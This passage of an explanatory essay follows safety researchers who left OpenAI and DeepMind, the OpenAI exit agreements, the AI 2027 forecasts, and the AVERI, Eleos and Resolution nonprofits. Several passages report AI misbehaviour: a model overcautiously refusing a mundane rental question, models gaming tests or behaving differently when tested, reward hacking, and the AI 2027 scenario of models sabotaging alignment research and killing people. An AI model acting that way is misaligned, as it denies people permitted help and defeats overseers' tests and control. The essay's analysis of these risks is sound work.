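Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He also said there was a chilling effect on publishing research about AGI risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. One might expect a researcher with that complaint to choose a nonprofit.

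### Where they went

The table covers Sutskever, Leike, the eight other leavers Goldman named, and three Superalignment team members who had left earlier. Gizmodo identifies Aschenbrenner and Saunders as members of the team, and Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* identifies Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Goldman's eight worked on AGI safety, but the article does not specify which of them were on the Superalignment team.

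| Person | On the Superalignment team? | Next employer | Employer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Yes, co-lead | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes, co-lead | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded | Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Unconfirmed since he left Anthropic in February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Unconfirmed since he lost a US government post in April 2026 |
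| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Jeffrey Wu | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Jonathan Uesato | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Steven Bills | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Yuri Burda | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Todor Markov | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Anthropic in April 2025, unconfirmed since |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Yes | Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund he founded | Situational Awareness LP |
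| Pavel Izmailov | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| William Saunders | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Four of the 13 joined another lab, Anthropic, assuming it was Markov's first employer after OpenAI, and two started companies. None has a confirmed first job after OpenAI at a university or nonprofit, or in independent work. The other seven are unconfirmed, but staff pages and professional profiles would probably confirm where most of them went.

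The dissolution can't explain all of these departures, because three people left before it. Saunders resigned in February 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April over an alleged leak, which he disputes, and Izmailov had also left. Of the ten who left in May 2024 or later, four joined Anthropic, Sutskever started a company, and the other five's destinations are unconfirmed. If all five had joined nonprofits, that would be half the group, and somebody would surely have noticed them arriving at organizations as small as ARC. Junior researchers could have moved without press coverage, though, and nobody has published a list of what became of the 25 people OpenAI reassigned.

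People may believe that a wave of Superalignment researchers joined nonprofits because some of OpenAI's governance researchers did. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and Cullen O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. But neither was a Superalignment researcher, and both had left OpenAI before it dissolved the team.

Leike left OpenAI complaining that his team couldn't get enough computing power, so he was unlikely to join an organization that had very little. The Superalignment plan needed frontier models and a lot of computing power, and only a few companies, including Anthropic, had both. Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over their priorities, but nothing in his posts suggests that he had stopped believing a frontier lab was the right place for this work.

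John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024. According to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025), he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left Anthropic after about six months.

These researchers therefore still seem to have believed that important work needs frontier access, even after their loyalty to OpenAI ended. Nonprofits missed an opportunity when some of the world's most experienced alignment researchers changed jobs. Those whose choices are known went to a company that could offer them the same kind of work.

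### Burns's four days in government

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Burns to run CAISI, the center where Christiano had worked on testing frontier models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives a harsher account, in which Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

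If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of where he had worked, despite knowing how labs test their models. A nonprofit that hires from Anthropic and wants to advise this administration could face the same suspicion.

### What leavers had to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that put their vested equity at risk if they criticized the company. Much of the pay at an AI company comes as equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work.

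In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox. It barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's follow-up report on how OpenAI got people to sign. Departing employees had as little as seven days to decide, although their original contracts had allowed 60. A week is very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings. OpenAI pressured those who held out, though it extended the deadline for people who objected.

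The secrecy also did harm because outsiders couldn't tell what a former employee's silence meant. When Saunders announced his resignation on LessWrong, someone asked why he had quit, and he answered "no comment". Readers couldn't know whether he had no complaint or wasn't allowed to make one. The same doubt would have applied to any nonprofit that hired from OpenAI. If it had published a mild report on an OpenAI model, readers couldn't have known whether the report was mild because the model was fairly safe or because its author stood to lose a large sum of money by writing a harsher one.

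Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024, and he seems to have been the first person to refuse. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could tell people that OpenAI had asked him to promise silence, and Piper's reporting followed. He still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that he was embarrassed. Markov later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusation.

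On May 23, 2024, OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This would cover Kokotajlo's equity too. The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from it.

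The exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the former employee. Senior employees are the most likely to have negotiated such a clause, and their criticism would carry the most weight. OpenAI also had leverage over former employees who held its shares. The shares were not publicly traded, so former employees could usually sell them only when the company organized a sale, and it could decide who took part. Those who planned to criticize OpenAI professionally therefore had reason to sell first.

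### Who could afford to criticize OpenAI

OpenAI's old terms were hardest on people who wanted to work as outside critics. A researcher who moved to Anthropic could keep a promise never to criticize OpenAI and still do the job, which was mostly research on Anthropic's models. Someone who joined an evaluator or a policy group might have to say in public that OpenAI's model was dangerous or its testing inadequate. They would probably also have given up future equity by joining a nonprofit, so what they had already earned mattered more.

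This threat could have kept people out of nonprofits before May 2024, but it is a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. Schulman left in August, and Goldman dates the departures of Burns and Markov to after the May resignations. OpenAI had dropped the threat by then, and all three still went to Anthropic.

Several of those who left began criticizing OpenAI in public. In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". In April 2025, Saunders, Wu, Markov, Kokotajlo and Hilton were among 12 former employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide.

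Markov was working for Anthropic when he signed, so a researcher did not have to join a nonprofit to criticize OpenAI by name. He had a financial reason not to sign, which a reader who suspected a competitor's employee of other motives might not expect. Much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Few outsiders would know that a critic had such a stake unless he told them, and a critic at a nonprofit who had sold all of their shares would not need to explain their finances.

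### Jacob Coxon's unvested equity

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 9, 2026, after four months and before any of his equity had vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he explained that employees must stay six months before their first equity vests. Axios contrasted him with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

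Kokotajlo was prepared to lose pay he had already earned, which OpenAI had threatened to take back. Coxon instead gave up pay he would have earned under an ordinary vesting schedule by waiting two more months, and there is no sign that Anthropic threatened him. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. This makes his warning more believable than the same warning from someone with shares to sell, at least to people who suspect that talk of dangerous AI is a way of advertising powerful AI.

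The Anthropic researcher resigned in a series of posts on X that drew more than 115 million views. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human help. He accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would start to skip steps in overseeing its models if the race continued. He had seen the work up close, but his warning was a prediction and not evidence that Anthropic had broken a rule.

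Coxon said that models now recognize when someone is testing them and reason about it, and that people who work with them see this every day. An outside evaluator that hired someone like him would learn how often this happens inside a lab, although METR and others can also see signs of it in the models they test.

Coxon still shared the labs' assumption that superhuman AI is coming soon, but he seemed to doubt that it will come no matter who builds it. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Kokotajlo had made a similar point about OpenAI two years earlier. He thought employees judged which views were reasonable based on what most colleagues believed and on their own incentives, so it was no surprise when a company concluded that humanity would be better off if it won the race.

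Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so on a strict reading he would fall outside the return flow even if he joined a nonprofit, much like Cunningham at METR. He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warnings concerned the whole industry, so OpenAI's shares would fall too if governments acted on them, whereas a critic of Anthropic alone might profit from shares in its rival.

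## The AI Futures Project, AVERI and Eleos: nonprofits and OpenAI's former governance staff

Three people who had worked on governance and readiness at OpenAI founded or joined nonprofits, while the Superalignment researchers whose next jobs are on record all went to companies. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies. Rosie Campbell joined Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them.

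The three moves count as return flow even though none of these nonprofits works on making models do what people intend. They count because an alignment method helps only if a company decides to use it, and governance staff work on such decisions. Brundage's teams at OpenAI started its external red teaming program, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also led the work on the first several system cards, the reports a company publishes on a new model's risks. Governance work needs little computing power, so it is easier to continue at a nonprofit than the research Jan Leike wanted to do.

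### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2027 its models take over its coding and then its research. Each generation helps build the next, and within about a year they are far better than the best people at every cognitive task. China steals a copy of the leading model. Staff notice signs that the models are sabotaging alignment research, someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other OpenBrain slows down for a few months and, with some luck, builds models that seem to be on their makers'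 side.

The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the four-hour exercise, in which 8 to 14 people play out a scenario that begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part.

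Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft in early 2024, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the narrative. Kokotajlo also supplied the year. When the project began, 2027 was his median estimate for AGI, meaning he thought it was as likely to arrive before then as after. He reasoned that models were already very good at most things except long tasks, that companies had barely begun training them for those tasks, and that no benchmark seemed likely to remain difficult for models after 2027.

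The team finished its detailed timing forecasts late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the story to make it more engaging. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

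### A curve that reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which Kokotajlo did not co-write, drew more criticism than any other part of the project. It estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle. In early 2025 the best model they used succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length, called the time horizon, was doubling every 4.5 months. Each then estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

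Going from 15 minutes to ten years of working time takes about 16 doublings, or roughly six years at a steady pace. But Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to faster growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6. Added together, even infinitely many of these doublings take only 45 months:

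4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45

On this curve, the 16 doublings take about three years. If a superhuman coder needed a time horizon a thousand times longer, it would arrive only about five months later. The full model makes further adjustments, for example for AI speeding up AI research, but much of the problem comes from assuming this curve. Under this assumption, the predicted date depends mostly on the 10%, which the forecasters fixed at a single value with little data to support it, and very little on how capable models are now or need to become.

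Lifland's defense is that some future AI will be better than the best person at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must eventually become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes few new skills, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. This is a fair argument for a curve that bends upward at some point, but not for a particular date. When the interviewer asked why 2027 rather than, say, 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

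He and Jurkovic had already corrected some of the work. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland revised his median under this method from 2027 to 2029. In December they disclosed a programming error that had shifted the model's median by about nine months, and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there was too little evidence to avoid it. The simulations make those judgments explicit so that others can dispute them, but they seem to be weak evidence that the judgments were right.

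### Later, then much sooner

The forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model and put full automation of coding three to five years later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that, on the measures they could quantify, AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By July, they thought the figure was closer to 75%.

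AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to favor a new measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers inside the companies. They conceded that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would.

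The biggest change came on November 10. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the fictional OpenBrain. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings for the model, the most aggressive on the team, had given a probability below 4% for a speedup this large by November.

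Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had been wrong but could not firmly explain why. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

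In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts. One objection concerns informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would be better off firing 98% of its researchers than giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, which by the same calculation implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

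This objection does limited damage, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Lifland and colleagues warned that self-reports might be too high. Tadepalli's point about computing power is harder to answer. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Anthropic probably did, and the extra chips would explain some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. If they explain a lot of it, the dates in the November update are too early. Tadepalli also noted that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how soon AI will surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

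Outsiders can't settle the argument about chips from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

### What Kokotajlo brought from OpenAI

*AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. That experience presumably helped most with the scenes in which the company's employees weigh warning signs against the fear of falling behind and one of them goes to the press. It was much less necessary for the numerical forecasts, because they began with METR's public data. The AI Futures Project lists seven staff members, and only Kokotajlo's biography includes a lab job.

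He already believed that powerful AI was near before he joined OpenAI. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast that anticipated models that reason step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. According to Astral Codex Ten, his job at OpenAI limited what he could say in public about the future. Leaving let him return to public forecasting, which he was already good at.

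The premise has held up fairly well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic about AI's speed, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Kokotajlo's record is weaker outside technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of the political, geopolitical and cultural predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had failed. This is a reason to be more skeptical of the committee vote in *AI 2027* than of its coding agents.

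The AI Futures Project rejects the other half of the lab premise, that superhuman AI will arrive no matter who builds it. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A frontier lab would be very unlikely to publish that recommendation, or a story in which a company much like itself helps to kill almost everyone. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and members of the team spoke at OpenAI. This shows that the labs paid attention to the project's work, but not that any of them changed a decision because of it.

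The project can publish without any company's permission, but its forecasts now depend on company cooperation because the evidence that changed them most came from inside Anthropic, through METR. If the labs stopped giving METR access, Kokotajlo's team would have to go back to public benchmarks, which it already found inadequate.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first in policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that role he told executives and the board how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. He announced his departure in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, writing that he thought neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready.

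He wanted to publish more freely. He had helped write OpenAI's rules for reviewing publications and still thought some limits were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be "less biased", since he found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day and thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought the company should do, and he expected to be more effective from outside at helping the rest of the world prepare.

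OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Obsolete's *End of an Era* pointed out that this news was buried in Brundage's departure announcement. Brundage was much kinder to OpenAI than Leike had been, and still recommended it to most people who wanted to have an impact, though he thought some policy research was better done elsewhere.

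OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept. He worried that the support could compromise his independence, or make people think it had.

### Four levels of assurance

AVERI, a think tank, launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework.

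Brundage and 47 co-authors set out the plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An auditor would need deep access to unpublished information to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and to judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the company's products and the organization as a whole, including how it uses unreleased models internally, protects its secrets and makes decisions about safety. System cards, which each report on a single model, leave much of this out.

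*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels run from limited to very high assurance, and auditors get more access and make more thorough checks at each higher level. The paper grades audits because two auditors can report the same finding based on very different evidence. An auditor who has mostly read documents chosen by the company can't promise as much as one who has searched its records and questioned its staff.

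Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest level is verification reliable enough to support a treaty between governments that don't trust each other.

Higher levels also have to deal with deliberate deception. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI company could likewise prepare for an inspection and behave differently afterwards. A model that recognizes tests could also behave differently during them, without anyone at the company intending it.

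### AVERI's money and results

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview, AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash. If so, Brundage accepted some of the kinds of support OpenAI had offered but declined cash, the kind most likely to look like a payment.

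AVERI's policy on donations from lab employees is looser than that of METR, which refuses them. An employee who wants her company audited may be a better supporter of AVERI than most foundations. But lab employees often own shares in their employers, so a donor could gain if her company already meets the standards AVERI recommends. Nobody has shown that donors influenced the four levels. AVERI could reduce the suspicion by publishing how much of the $7.5 million came from employees of each lab.

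AVERI has so far produced mostly written work. It has gathered a large group of experts behind a definition and a scale for audits, but no frontier lab seems to have publicly committed to an audit at one of its levels. In April 2026 Brundage was still arguing for audits and pointing out weaknesses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall showed that a lab will sometimes let outsiders study how it uses AI internally, and the redactions in it showed why AVERI wants standards for access.

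AVERI depends heavily on company cooperation, at least until a law requires audits. Brundage hopes insurers and business customers will demand audits, which would give companies a commercial reason to agree. Someone who had never worked at a lab could accept that argument. But Brundage also said he had learned at OpenAI that companies were still "figuring out the norms of this kind of thing", while an outsider could more easily have assumed that they had settled procedures.

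Brundage believes AI capabilities are improving very quickly and governments need to act sooner. He used to tell people that forecasting AI progress was not the best use of their time, since many good policies don't depend on the exact date. He changed his mind because he decided that most policymakers won't act unless the problem seems urgent. He expected to lose some inside information by leaving, but thought public evidence was enough to make the case, and that people would be less likely to dismiss it as hype.

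He also wrote in the post that he had a strong sense that "feeling the AGI", or being viscerally convinced that it is coming, is easier inside the industry. He couldn't say why, because he saw no large gap between the models in the labs and those available to the public. If he was right about that, better information doesn't explain lab employees' conviction, and they may have convinced one another. AVERI's proposals depend little on that conviction, because checking a company's safety claims is worthwhile even if superhuman AI is decades away.

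### Campbell and the welfare of AI systems

Campbell resigned a few weeks after Brundage, a close colleague. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reports that his exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team prompted her decision. She wrote to colleagues that she could no longer see a place for her kind of policy research at OpenAI, and urged them to take seriously that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

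MATS's mentor profile *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* lists Campbell as Eleos's managing director. She had worked at nonprofits before joining OpenAI, leading the Partnership on AI's work on safety-critical systems and serving as assistant director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. At OpenAI she led a team called Policy Frontiers, which according to Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell* tried to anticipate important policy issues that others were neglecting.

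Her work there included digital sentience, the possibility that an AI system could have experiences, so OpenAI had paid her to develop the interest she brought to Eleos. Her interest is a poor example of an assumption imported from a lab, though, because she left when OpenAI no longer seemed to have room for this sort of work. Eleos can pursue the question freely, whereas a company that sells the use of its models has an obvious reason to avoid finding out that they can suffer.

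It's harder to say how much Campbell's lab experience has improved the answers. Research on AI consciousness draws on philosophy and neuroscience, which she did not learn at OpenAI. Eleos's chief scientist, Dillon Plunkett, leads its experiments. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett* lists a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and a spell as an Anthropic Fellow, so he has some lab experience of his own. Campbell's work on tests for dangerous capabilities is relevant in one respect, since she would know how a company uses an uncertain measurement to make a decision about a model.

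Eleos's work doesn't depend on superhuman AI being near, because a system could be worse than people at most tasks and still have welfare, as animals do. Rapid progress does make the question of AI welfare more pressing, since companies may soon run enormous numbers of more sophisticated models.

Eleos much more visibly assumes that progress needs the companies' cooperation. Its priorities, as listed in MATS's profile, include engaging more with frontier labs by working out how to influence them, building relationships and finding ways to be useful. An organization that wants to be useful to a lab may hesitate to embarrass it. Eleos has a good independent reason to take that risk. If it concluded that a model could probably suffer, the company that trained the model would be the one able to change it, and Campbell knows better than most philosophers whom to contact.

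## Resolution: from DeepMind through government to a large nonprofit

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British government in December 2023, and in June 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Within weeks of its launch, Resolution had a grant of up to $160 million, compared with the $7.5 million that AVERI had started with.

### From OpenAI to the British government

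Irving has a doctorate in computational physics and once worked on simulations at Pixar. After working at Google Brain, he joined OpenAI in 2017, where he helped develop debate and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and hired Beth Barnes. In early 2019 he wrote a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the idea was simple: text on the internet contains good and bad ways of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones. Labs later built reasoning models in roughly this way, though he had expected them to do so sooner.

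At DeepMind he led teams that built the company's first large language models. When he left for UK AISI, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which had the newest models and the most computing power.

In *Reflections on AISI*, a post about leaving the institute, he called his earlier view "a bad take". He had underrated independent research because, as he put it uncharitably, he had his "AI lab blinders on". He explained that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or a complete view of a frontier model's internals. Lab teams take on that work because they have an advantage at it, and then easily come to see it as the most important work. Cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" narrow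 the choice further. The labs can end up trying the same few strategies even if nobody suppresses an idea and every team chooses its next project sensibly.

Irving brought this assumption from the lab to government and changed his mind only after he had spent time outside the lab. He was about to start an independent organization when he wrote the post, so he had a reason to praise independent research, but he could have praised it without admitting that he had been wrong about it.

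UK AISI hired him as a research director and later made him chief scientist. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spread about 80% of it across most of the institute's research teams. He also learned that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign governments were more receptive to research by METR or Apollo Research when UK AISI presented it alongside its own than when the nonprofits presented it themselves.

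He left UK AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and called it his favorite job to date. He now thinks many safety researchers at labs should leave for governments or nonprofits. The labs have so many of them that one more adds less there than elsewhere, and colleagues would take over some of the work of anyone who left. He thinks it would probably be bad if they all went into government at once.

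### Seven founders and one funder

Irving is the only one of Resolution's seven founders whose lab jobs appear in its launch announcement, though its research directors all report to him. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to do alignment research and became head of research at the nonprofit Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi also came from Timaeus. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI's alignment team. Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the team's research fund, the Alignment Project, and before that built a headhunting service at 80,000 Hours, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

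The Alignment Project gave the founders from UK AISI practice at supporting research outside the labs. It had raised £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of the money came from OpenAI, which announced a $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and acknowledged that no single organization can make AGI safe.

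The founders launched under the name Sequent. Two weeks later they changed it because a friend's startup had taken the same name a month earlier, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $108 million unconditionally and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put the total at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. The grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

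At launch, the founders wanted the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later notice on the Effective Altruism job board offered $198,000 a year for an operations post in an organization growing to more than 60 people in six months. Even with 80 staff, the unconditional money would be $1.35 million per person, which leaves a lot for computing. Resolution will spend the computing money on using existing models and running small and medium-sized experiments, and plans no large training runs.

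No AI company funds Resolution, so it is financially independent of the labs for now. It depends entirely on Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. It hopes to raise much more later from a mix of sources, and expects a large increase in donations to AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic lists its shares. If Resolution takes that money, it will face the same question as AVERI about donors with a stake in the companies.

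### Why Irving distrusts tests on current models

Irving describes the labs' strategy as a mix of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching for bad behavior so they can eliminate it. He thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will keep working once models are much more capable than the people overseeing them.

Irving has disagreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about this since they worked together at OpenAI. When they sketched the question on blackboards around 2018, Amodei thought that a model trained on enough good behavior would generalize to good behavior as it grew. Irving expected a sudden change around human level, because none of the training data would come from beyond that level.

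Part of his distrust comes from training models himself. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it kept answering questions politely but wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a much more capable model would not make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused a mundane question about his rental contract as if it were a cyberattack. This reply is weak because an overcautious refusal, which may have come from a filter attached to the model, is little evidence of whether a highly capable model would turn on people.

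Irving draws an analogy to the board game Go. A program that trains against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to strong players. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, says he got worse in the same way when he played too many weak opponents. People who supervise an AI smarter than themselves are in the weak opponent's position, and the AI may learn to do whatever impresses them.

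Reed pointed out that this should hold back dangerous abilities too, since a program trained against a weak opponent is bad at Go. Irving replied that developers notice when a model is weak. While building AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes produced versions that looked superhuman against copies of themselves but lost to a person, so it adjusted the training and tried again. A company that releases a highly capable model with bad aims may not get a second try. If 20% of new models failed to improve and 20% were misaligned, each failure to improve would set a company back one generation of models, but a misaligned model could be catastrophic for everyone.

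The argument depends on misalignment staying hidden until it is catastrophic. Labs do catch smaller failures and work on them. But Irving notes that their released models still reward hack, or game the measure of success instead of doing the task, even though the labs have tried very hard to stop it.

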